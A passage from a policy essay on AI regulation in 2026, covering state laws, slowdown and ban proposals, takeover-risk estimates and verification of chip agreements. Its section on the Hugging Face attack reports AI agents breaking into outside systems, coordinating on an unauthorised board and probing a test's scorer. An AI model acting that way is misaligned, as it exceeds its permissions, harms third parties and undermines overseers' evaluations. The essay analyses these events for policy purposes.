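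Colorado also weakened its law. Its 2024 AI Act dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's complaint that the state dropped important safety and testing requirements. EPIC also argues that neither the president nor an agency has the authority to override state law. It may be right, but a legislature that fears a long lawsuit or the loss of federal money may back down anyway.

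### A test with eleven measures

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) propose in *GPS-BENCH* that governments adopt an AI rule when it addresses something the public worries about and costs industry little. To test this, they scored eleven real measures for public salience from 0 to 1, counting 0.6 or above as high, and rated each measure's cost to industry as low, medium or high.

| | Low or medium cost | High cost |
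|---|---|---|
| **High salience** | 3 of 3 adopted: rules on election deepfakes, AI voices in robocalls, and sexual images made without consent | No measures |
| **Lower salience** | 2 of 3 adopted: an anti-discrimination law and an executive order passed, but an attempt to make voluntary commitments binding did not | 1 of 5 adopted: transparency duties for general-purpose models passed, but a frontier licence with liability, a comprehensive federal law, a binding frontier law and a ban on facial recognition did not |

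The results fit the theory, but eleven cases are too few to support a strong conclusion. Six of the eleven measures were adopted, so three picked at random would all be adopted ones about 12% of the time. A bigger problem is that none of the eleven was both popular and expensive, so the test can't show whether public concern could overcome industry opposition.

Cost alone explains the results almost as well. Governments adopted five of the six cheaper measures and only one of the five expensive ones. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time. Salience adds little to cost as an explanation, because the cheaper measures mostly passed whether or not the public was worried.

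The ratings are also open to doubt. Le and colleagues coded the costs themselves after each measure's fate was known, and knowing that a bill failed can easily make it seem more expensive. They based salience on polls about deepfakes, scams, jobs and bias, which record people's answers but not how much an issue affects their vote. None of the polls they cite for these scores covers catastrophic risk, yet they give the frontier licence a precise salience score of 0.40. They also count an executive order as adopted even if the next president revokes it.

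A second part of the study used language models to play politicians, companies and voters. In this simulation, a frontier licence had an 8% chance of adoption in normal times and an 82% chance after an AI attack on an electricity grid. Le and colleagues say that these are estimates from role-playing agents and that only their order and direction of change are meaningful. The same method correctly predicted 37 of 48 real decisions, but some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data. A light rule on reporting large training runs had only an 18% chance of adoption in normal times in the simulation, though California and New York adopted broader disclosure laws before any such attack.

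The study then multiplies each rule's chance of adoption by an effectiveness score. A ban on AI voices in robocalls gets 0.82 × 0.8 = 0.66, and the frontier licence gets 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.06. But the effectiveness score measures only how well each rule would deal with its own problem. A rule that stops most scam calls and a rule that prevents most AI catastrophes receive the same effectiveness score, so we can't tell from the ranking which one would prevent more harm.

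These findings come from an appendix on an earlier system, which Le and colleagues describe as superseded and do not claim as a result of their paper. Their main study covers far more measures and suggests that a measure's chance of adoption depends heavily on where it is proposed. They scored predictions by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of adopted measures predicted correctly and the share of failed measures predicted correctly. Predictions based only on the jurisdiction scored 0.86. A language model given the bill but no information about the events before it scored 0.80.

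The frontier laws fit the idea that cheap measures pass, with some exceptions. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act were cheap and passed, although their salience was probably low. SB 1047 was expensive and failed, but it closely resembles one of the eleven measures, so it isn't independent evidence. Utah's bill is a clear exception. It was no more expensive than SB 53 and included popular protections for children, but it failed because of the White House. The EU's rules passed despite being expensive, and Le and colleagues attribute them to Europe's regulatory culture. Both exceptions suggest that a measure's chances depend on who can block it as well as on what it costs.

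### Do disclosure laws lead to stronger ones?

Critics say legislatures pass only what the industry will accept. California and New York both removed their most demanding clauses after companies objected. California's auditor laws do not require audits, and the White House Accord leaves companies to police themselves. Several developers were already publishing safety plans before SB 53 required them to. Some of the experts whose work supports these measures are also close to the industry. Two contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, and another now works for the California office that receives incident reports.

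AI companies cannot block every law they oppose. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it, and the EU adopted its rules over strong objections from developers. Companies also disagree with one another. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while trade groups were still fighting it. But American legislatures have not yet imposed a large burden on frontier developers against their united opposition.

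Defenders reply that disclosure laws prepare the way for stronger ones. Ziosi calls SB 53 a first step and notes that it has already inspired laws in New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act uses the same training threshold, so federal legislators did not have to invent one. Disclosure can also make later rules easier to comply with, because a company that already keeps records of its safety tests has less to do when an auditor asks for them. On 18 November, California published recommendations for safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers, according to Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. Newsom is now asking for laws that would address some of the same issues as SB 1047, which he vetoed.

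However, neither the auditor laws nor the recommendations yet require developers to do anything they could have refused to do in 2025. Legislatures can also weaken laws they have passed, as Colorado's did. It is too early to say that California's sequence is typical, and the attack on Hugging Face may have contributed more to the November recommendations than SB 53 did.

The long-term effect of a weak federal law could depend on whether it preempts stronger state laws. If Congress adopts the disclosure duties and preempts anything stricter, states will be unable to add stronger duties on the same subjects until Congress acts again. If the federal law sets only a minimum, California could turn its recommendations into law and other states could follow. An advocate who accepts a weak federal law as a first step should therefore care at least as much about its preemption clause as about its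 safety clauses.

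## Can a slowdown or a ban win support?

None of the laws passed by California, New York, Illinois and the European Union limits how fast a developer may build more capable models. A company that obeys all of them can still start its next training run as soon as it has the chips. Slowing or stopping development would take much more political will, because people with authority would have to accept greater sacrifices. The four main proposals for doing so differ in who would have to agree.

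| Proposal | Who has to agree | Who backs it | Who opposes it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company pauses its own work | Its executives | OpenAI and Anthropic, for limited periods | Nobody can block it, but rivals gain from it | Several pauses |
| Frontier developers slow down together | The leading developers, and probably a government | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, with words of support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk | Mark Zuckerberg, President Trump | No agreed speed |
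| One country bans superintelligence | In the United States, Congress and the president | Senator Bernie Sanders, Representative Greg Casar | Trump | A bill, but no law |
| Several countries agree on limits | At least the United States and China | Two American non-profits, the AI Futures Project and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Trump | Talks about risks, but no limits |

Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task.

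All four proposals are expensive for AI companies, and their main justification is the fear of losing control of AI. The broad-motive argument and the rival explanation based on cost therefore both predict that the proposals will fail. Failure can't show which explanation is right, so the partial successes are more useful evidence.

### Companies that pause their own work

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but its February 2026 safety policy dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The condition makes commercial sense, because a company with a long lead can pause and stay ahead. But it removes the promise when competition is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to skip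 precautions.

Six months later, Anthropic paused some of its work anyway. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a two-week pause that August in reinforcement learning on models meant for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In late September it again paused training of its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

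Both companies acted after their models had attacked or probed computers they had no permission to enter. Customers, courts and governments object to break-ins whatever they think about a future AI takeover, so the companies had commercial, legal and political reasons to pause. Each company could also choose what to pause and when to resume. The pauses show that a developer will give up weeks of work after something has gone wrong, but they are weak evidence that it would give up a year of work to prevent something that hasn't happened yet.

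### Slowing down together

A company that pauses alone loses ground, so some executives want rivals to slow down at the same time. Supporters call this "pacing", as in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* and Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that governments cooperate. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

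The companies made firm promises only about letting evaluators in, the least demanding part of the plan because it doesn't require them to slow down training. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Altman and Musk endorsed pacing but did not name a speed that their companies would keep to.

Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He cited Meta's decision to delay one of its own models. Leaving the decision to each company works if the company that takes a risk also suffers most of the harm, but a company whose model escapes and attacks other people's computers does not.

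A voluntary slowdown works only if every leading developer takes part. If four of five equally advanced developers agree to spend two years on work that would normally take one, the fifth will finish when the others are halfway through, and the company that refused to slow down will have the most capable model. Competitors that jointly hold back a product may also break antitrust law, even if they do it for safety, so they would probably want a government's approval first.

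Trump has shown no interest in supporting a slowdown or a ban. He said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

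### A ban in one country

A law would also bind companies that refused to cooperate. Sanders and Casar, two of the most left-wing members of Congress, have a bill to ban superintelligence, but support for a ban extends well beyond the left. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition until the public strongly supports building the technology and there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Steve Bannon signed it, as did the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In Canada, the campaign group ControlAI got members of parliament from several parties to sign a statement, and parliament held hearings on the risk.

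To ban superintelligence, legislators would have to define it before anyone had built it. The usual proposal is to limit the computing power used in training, because inspectors can measure that in advance, while a model's abilities become clear only once it exists. But a low limit would stop harmless models, and a high one could allow a dangerous model that a team had trained efficiently.

A ban on superintelligence ought to cost less than it sounds, because it wouldn't take any existing product off the market. But Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed an international agreement to prohibit large training runs.) In Wilson's terms, a few companies and their investors would bear very large costs, while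 the benefits would be spread over everyone. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, as they already do against much milder rules.

The Sanders–Casar bill faces the same 3 January deadline as the FRONTIER Act. Even if Democrats passed it in the next Congress, Trump could veto it. A government that wanted a ban might also hesitate to act alone, because it could fall behind rival countries that kept developing AI.

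### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have the leading AI developers, so any international limit would have to include both. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI risks and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. In the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's State Council calls it an "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he dislikes the usual term, so the American name is not evidence that the two countries are moving towards limits on superintelligence.

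Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described modest aims on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, The Straits Times reported.

Those differences were clear at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate so that AI always stays under human control. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was almost entirely positive, though some negative aspects needed care, and that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, Rediff's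 *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. China's state news agency quoted Xi only on human control in general, so Bessent's account is the main evidence for the military pledge.

The summit produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Washington had tightened its chip controls a few days earlier, and Beijing was threatening countermeasures. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

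Talks are easy to agree to because neither government has to give up a model or a chip. They could still be useful. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese power company without instructions, for example, officials could quickly explain that nobody in Washington had ordered the attack. But talks don't slow AI development in either country.

China may have more reason than the United States to accept a limit. Todd points out that China is behind in the race and also concerned about the risks. If both countries stopped at the same level of AI, the United States would give up its lead for an enforced tie. That makes Chinese agreement more plausible but the deal harder to defend in Congress.

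### How much would political will achieve?

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by how much political will they require. More political will gives developers more lead time to spend on safety work before competition forces them to move on.

| Plan | Who acts | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
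| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, using its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside an AI company, with limited computing power | Hardly any |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt also puts the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from people, at 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. If he is right, moving from Plan D to Plan A would remove 84% of the risk.

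His later estimates, made while working on a scenario called *AI 2040*, are less encouraging. They put the risk at about 19% under Plan A and still about 45% under Plan D, so switching from Plan D to Plan A would remove 58% of the risk. No government had tried Plan A between the two sets of estimates. The figures are one researcher's personal judgements, and nobody can check them against past takeovers. His ranking of the plans is easier to defend than the percentages, since more time for safety work should help unless the delay causes problems of its own.

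Greenblatt concluded that people should focus on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. Some advocates object that he treats political will as fixed, when campaigners could try to increase it.

An invented example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the world ends up in Plan D, and a company's safety team could lower the risk there from 45% to 44%. Its work would remove 0.6 percentage points of risk on average. On Greenblatt's revised figures, a campaign that moved the world from Plan D to Plan A would remove 26 points, so it would match the safety team if it raised the chance of that move by about 2.3 percentage points. On his original figures, 1.6 points would be enough.

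A single campaign might not change Plan A's chances by even 0.2 percentage points, let alone two, because the plan needs an agreement between rival superpowers. Campaigners could also try something less ambitious, such as persuading one company's leaders to use their lead for safety, as in Plan C, which doesn't require a treaty.

### The AI 2040 scenario

*AI 2040*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario of Plan A. It is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction, and Greenblatt is one of its six named authors. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Without their action, it would have arrived in 2030.

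*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how this happens:

1. In the late 2020s, several alarming advances convince the US government that it has lost control of the situation. The president proposes joint rules to China, and China agrees.
2. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips. They also trace existing chips, partly through manufacturers' customer records, and find about 98.5% of them.
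3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can see what the other is doing.
4. In the early 2030s they let companies train more capable models, and both countries raise the permitted level at the same time.
5. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI that matches the best human minds. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment.
6. Around 2040, once they are very sure that AI is aligned, they let development continue to superintelligence.

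People living through this slowdown might not recognise it as one. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a scenario in which the economy roughly doubles every year, the government pays every citizen a share of the new wealth, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. A president would therefore have to defend limits on AI during the largest loss of jobs in American history.

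The scenario sets the delay at about a decade, on the view that a much longer one would be dangerous. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and *Introducing Plan A* says the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A government could also train a secret military AI on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors never found. By the scenario's calculations, this would take more than ten years to give the cheating country a decisive advantage.

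The scenario explains at length why China would agree, but assumes that the United States makes only good choices. It therefore shows what a government could do with political will, but little about where that will would come from. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement made a similar objection, that the plan seems to assume politicians will see AI by 2028 as people in AI safety do, as a race to superintelligence. The reader also thought that a worried US government might simply take over the AI companies, a possibility the scenario leaves out.

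The AI policy researcher Séb Krier objects that Plan A "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls this a serious mischaracterisation. Some detail is hard to avoid, because neither government could judge whether a deal was safe to sign without knowing who would inspect what.

### Checking that a rival has stopped

Verification means checking that the other side is keeping an agreement. It affects political feasibility because a leader who signs without it has to explain to legislators why their country should trust a rival that would gain by cheating. Scher and Thiergart (2024) review verification methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assuming that the cheater might be a government with plenty of money and skilled spies.

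Without any new technology, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none left the building. Future chips could instead prove their approximate location by measuring how long signals took to travel to and from known servers. That would be less intrusive, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make that chip appear to be somewhere else.

Inspectors who know where chips are still need to check what they are used for. A data centre could keep a record of every job it runs, so that inspectors can rerun some of the jobs and compare the results. For example, a hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If inspectors confirm that 6.9 million went to permitted work, the remaining 300,000 are too few for a forbidden training run that needs 2 million.

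The training might still have taken place across seven such data centres, with part of the work hidden in each. Scher and Thiergart therefore like the idea of limiting the flow of data in and out of a small group of chips. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, which requires little data transfer, but not to share a large training run efficiently with chips elsewhere.

Most of the verification methods Scher and Thiergart review need years of development, though a tamper-resistant device that could be added to existing chips might take less than two. *Introducing Plan A* gives a similar estimate of one to two years for the technology in its scenario, though its author has recommended grants to organisations that are building it. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could be verified even if governments needed them very soon, because inspectors with enough access can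 make up for missing technology.

Access is a political problem, however, because the less developed the verification technology is, the more sites each government has to open to its rival, including military data centres. Barnett finds some encouragement in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Better technology would let governments agree while revealing less, so research on verification could make a future treaty more feasible. Like alignment research, this work needs only funding to begin.

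### Does delay make restraint harder?

Barnett argues that stopping AI development will be less practical if governments wait until the danger is clearer. One reason is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. He cites estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of three to 60 each year.

In the data centre example, the forbidden run needed 2 million chip-hours and the inspectors could not account for 300,000. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the same run will need only about 222,000 chip-hours after two years, and a cheat could hide it in a single data centre. If training becomes 60 times as efficient each year, the run would fall below 300,000 chip-hours in less than six months. Inspectors would then have to account for a larger share of the work or monitor much smaller groups of chips. Either would make the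 agreement more intrusive.

Creating a dangerous model would be an even bigger setback. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once such a model existed, governments would have to watch small computer clusters as well as giant data centres. Deleting the model would not reassure a rival, because training normally leaves many copies on different machines and nobody can yet prove that all of them have been deleted.

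Barnett thinks it would be almost impossible to reverse gains in training efficiency or the creation or release of a dangerous model. He thinks the spread of untracked chips and society's dependence on AI would be difficult but possible to undo. He considers governments' refusal to accept inspections and AI companies' influence easier to reverse. If he is right, today's political obstacles may be less permanent than the technical ones that are building up.

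Todd expects political will to grow over the same period, as AI becomes more powerful and probably more unpopular, and thinks an event such as an AI escaping could push governments into action. The danger is that governments become willing to stop development only once stopping is no longer practical.

Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and recommends acting early because of that uncertainty. People could use the same reasoning against almost any new technology, so the downsides of acting early matter a lot. He wants governments to track AI chips, keep chipmaking in few places, develop ways of monitoring chips, require developers to report what their models can do, and talk to China, but he doesn't ask for a halt now.

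Chip tracking also appeals to legislators who only want to stop smuggling to China. But if export controls push China into building its own chip industry, they will spread the chipmaking that Barnett wants to keep concentrated.

### The case against slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown can point to the people it would harm. If AI leads to new medical treatments, some patients who would have lived will die during a delay. *Introducing Plan A* supports a slowdown but accepts that preventing technological progress has historically been one of the worst possible bets. A long delay would also leave the world without AI's help against other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

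Suppose that getting advanced AI a year earlier would save 10 million lives, out of a world population of 8 billion. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.125 percentage points, or one in 800. That reduction would seem small to anyone who takes Greenblatt's estimates seriously, but not to someone who considers a takeover practically impossible. The case for delay also depends on whether it would lower the risk at all.

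Slowing down only the careful developers might raise the risk, because less careful ones could take the lead. If a pause came too early, the public could lose patience before the most dangerous systems existed, and safety researchers would have only weaker models to study. If companies kept buying chips during the pause, progress might also be unusually sudden when it ended.

These objections are strongest against a pause by one company or one country. Todd wants a verified slowdown that includes China, and doubts that a complete, indefinite pause is feasible or even desirable. He thinks an extra year at the point when AI begins to speed up its own development could greatly reduce the risk with little downside, and would be much easier to win support for. But if Barnett is right that there may be no clear warning, officials could easily miss the moment to slow down.

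A slowdown would also concentrate power, because officials would have to decide who may train a model and could use that authority to reward friends or punish critics. Verification makes it harder for the United States and China to cheat each other, but it does much less to prevent the two governments from misusing their joint control over nearly all of the world's AI chips.

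## Do incidents, voters and money change what can pass?

The political will for a slowdown can change when an accident frightens politicians or an election replaces them, and donors can try to influence who gets elected. In July 2026, AI agents broke into another company. In November, voters gave Democrats both chambers of Congress after two rival networks of AI donors had spent about $117 million. By early December, these events had changed politicians' promises much more than the law.

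### When does a shock produce a law?

An incident can lead to new policy if people with authority notice it, take it as evidence of a danger they should reduce, and have a remedy available. Many incidents fail one of these conditions. If an agent escapes from its test environment and the developer tells nobody, legislators have nothing to respond to. If they hear about it but blame a careless engineer, they may see no reason to regulate AI. And if they accept that the agent was dangerous but nobody can say what would have stopped it, they can do little more than hold hearings.

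American aviation shows how slow the process can be even when conditions are good. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Controllers did not keep aircraft apart in that airspace, so the crews had to see and avoid each other. The cause was easy to understand, and experts already knew much of the remedy, which was more radar and a single authority over civilian and military traffic. The airlines had good reason to want better traffic control, and the government paid for most of it. Even so, Congress did not create the single authority until August 1958, after military jets had hit two more airliners that spring.

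### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in July 2026 when the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for download. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that a swarm of its agents had probably carried out the attack.

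METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reported on the agents in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

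Legislators heard about the attack partly because the victim, Hugging Face, disclosed it. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until four days afterward, and California later decided that its incident-reporting law did not cover the case. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, the news might have taken much longer to come out.

Politicians could treat the attack as a hacking problem, since breaking into a company's computers is a familiar crime, and ask who should pay for the damage. They could also treat it as a control problem, because no person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, and it traced the breaches to misconfigured tests. That made it easier to treat the attack as a hacking problem, because companies can fix a configuration without a new law.

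Congress responded in both ways. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes bills from both parties, many of them proposed after the attack. Crowell & Moring lists some of the bills under cybersecurity and others under frontier model safety.

| Response | What it involves | Main problem addressed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
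| AI Agent Accountability Act and CLAIM Act | Making developers and operators liable when their agents hack someone | Hacking | Proposed |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal guidance on how organisations should track and limit agents | Both | Proposed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A duty to be able to shut a system down | Control | Proposed |
| OpenAI's internal changes | More monitoring, and pauses in some training | Both | Carried out |

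The Stop Rogue AI Act is the clearest attempt to combine the two interpretations. Its sponsors, a Democrat and a Republican, cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of AI launching a cyberattack without people noticing or intervening. Their proposed controls, such as checking who an agent belongs to and monitoring what it does, resemble those that companies already use on employees.

Not everything that followed the attack resulted from it. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had already published a draft in June. The AI Kill Switch Act reached the House on 23 July, three days after OpenAI's discovery, so work on it had probably begun earlier. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission's current investigation of several AI companies began before OpenAI disclosed the incident. In September, however, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry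 into OpenAI's part in the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

None of the bills in the table had become law by early December. In mid-September, the House had one week left before its election break, and its Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed. WLRN reports that President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". OpenAI changed its own practices within weeks because it didn't need a vote to do so. On 9 September, it called for mandatory national rules.

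Five months is a short time for Congress, which took more than two years to reform aviation after the Grand Canyon collision. But the AI bills also face obstacles that aviation reform did not. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and politicians who want to respond disagree about whether the answer is lawsuits, shutdown switches or a ban on superintelligence. AI companies would have to pay for most of the proposed safeguards. The attack did, however, give legislators who worry only about hackers a reason to support control bills too.

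Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry and intelligence to assess the cause and advise Congress. Its assessment could matter a great deal, because the first credible account of an incident may determine whether politicians see it as a hacking problem or a control problem.

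### Did voters care about AI?

Many Americans say they are worried about AI when pollsters ask. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% thought it was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two-thirds of midterm voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would harm society more than it would help.

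It is less clear how much this worry affected their votes. NBC also asked voters how much each of five issues mattered to their choice for the House. AI and data centres came last, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026). 23% of voters called them crucial and 56% called them a "crucial or major factor", compared with 90% for government corruption and 89% for the cost of living. On average, voters gave a "crucial or major" rating to more than two of these three issues.

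Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, got a very different answer when it asked what had driven people's votes. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said in a discussion that AI was the "bottom option", at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states is consistent with this. Most of them named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*.

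These results are compatible because a voter can call several issues important but can name only one as having mattered most. The 56% is evidence that candidates could benefit from talking about AI, while the 1% suggests that few voters would punish a legislator over AI alone. NBC's question also combined AI with data centres, so some of the 56% may have been thinking about a data centre near their home.

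If 200,000 people vote in a congressional district and 2,000 of them (1%) switch from one candidate to the other because of AI, the margin changes by 4,000 votes, or two percentage points. That can decide a close race, but a legislator who won by 20 points can safely ignore those voters.

### What were people voting against?

The most direct votes on AI's growth were about data centres. On 3 November, voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for data centres and other developments.

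Those places were not typical of the country. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. In the small Ohio city of Trenton, neighbours gathered signatures for a ban after hearing of plans for a data centre there, and 80 per cent of voters approved the ban. Residents who don't mind data centres have no reason to organise a vote, so 40 out of 41 overstates national opposition to data centres.

A survey of 1,000 adults that August is a better guide. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, written by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that 65% opposed building data centres in their own communities, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* likewise reports that big majorities of voters opposed a data centre in their community.

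Candidates noticed voters' opposition to data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had all taken a hard line on data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt approvals until the state legislature passed protections. In Pennsylvania, Paige Cognetti won a seat in Congress. *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) reports that her campaign compared technology companies to the big companies that had once left the state with "their mess to clean up".

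It is hard to tell how many of these candidates would have won anyway. About four in ten voters said they wanted to express opposition to Trump, and Democrats did well almost everywhere. The August survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics, but this correlation can't show that data centres changed anyone's vote.

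Utah offers stronger evidence because the contest was within one party, so neither a national swing to the Democrats nor dislike of Trump explains the outcome well. Stuart Adams, the longest-serving Senate president in the state's history, had championed Stratos, a huge AI campus north of the Great Salt Lake. Residents feared that it would drain scarce water and strain the electricity grid. In June he lost the Republican primary to Stephanie Hollist by 43% to 34%, and two county commissioners who had backed the project also lost.

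Fear of catastrophe seems to have played a small part in this opposition. When the August survey asked people why they opposed data centres, in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Another 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry, and one of them wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental effects had grown over the previous year.

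Some people who study or advise on these campaigns see wider worries behind the complaints. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, says anxiety about AI influenced how people viewed the data centres. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard voters complain less about any specific harm than about a world moving faster and slipping out of their control. Young union members in Michigan told him they feared for careers they had barely begun. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether the buildings would be used for surveillance.

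A few politicians mentioned the gravest risks. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won decisively, spoke on election night of technology leaders who build bunkers while warning of human extinction. But voters' clearest demands were about land, water, electricity and jobs. A new member of Congress who claims a mandate to prevent an AI takeover is overstating what voters asked for, though polls show some support for tighter rules on AI in general.

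These local measures also provide some evidence on whether a policy can pass when it is expensive for industry. None of the eleven measures that Le and colleagues scored was both popular and expensive for industry, but voters have passed bans on data centres, which can end a developer's entire project. However, voters decided directly, so companies had no legislature to lobby, and a company that loses a site in Trenton can look for another town. A national rule would face much stronger resistance because companies could not avoid it by moving a few miles.

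If enough places refused data centres, AI development might slow for reasons unrelated to loss of control. A coalition that relied on these local objections would be fragile, because someone who objects to noise and high electricity bills may have no complaint about a quiet site with its own power supply, even if the company uses it to train a dangerous model.

### What did the money buy?

Two networks of super PACs tried to influence the election in their favor. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to federal candidates. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit, which published them while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

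| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter safety rules |
| Backers | Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others | Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei and others |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
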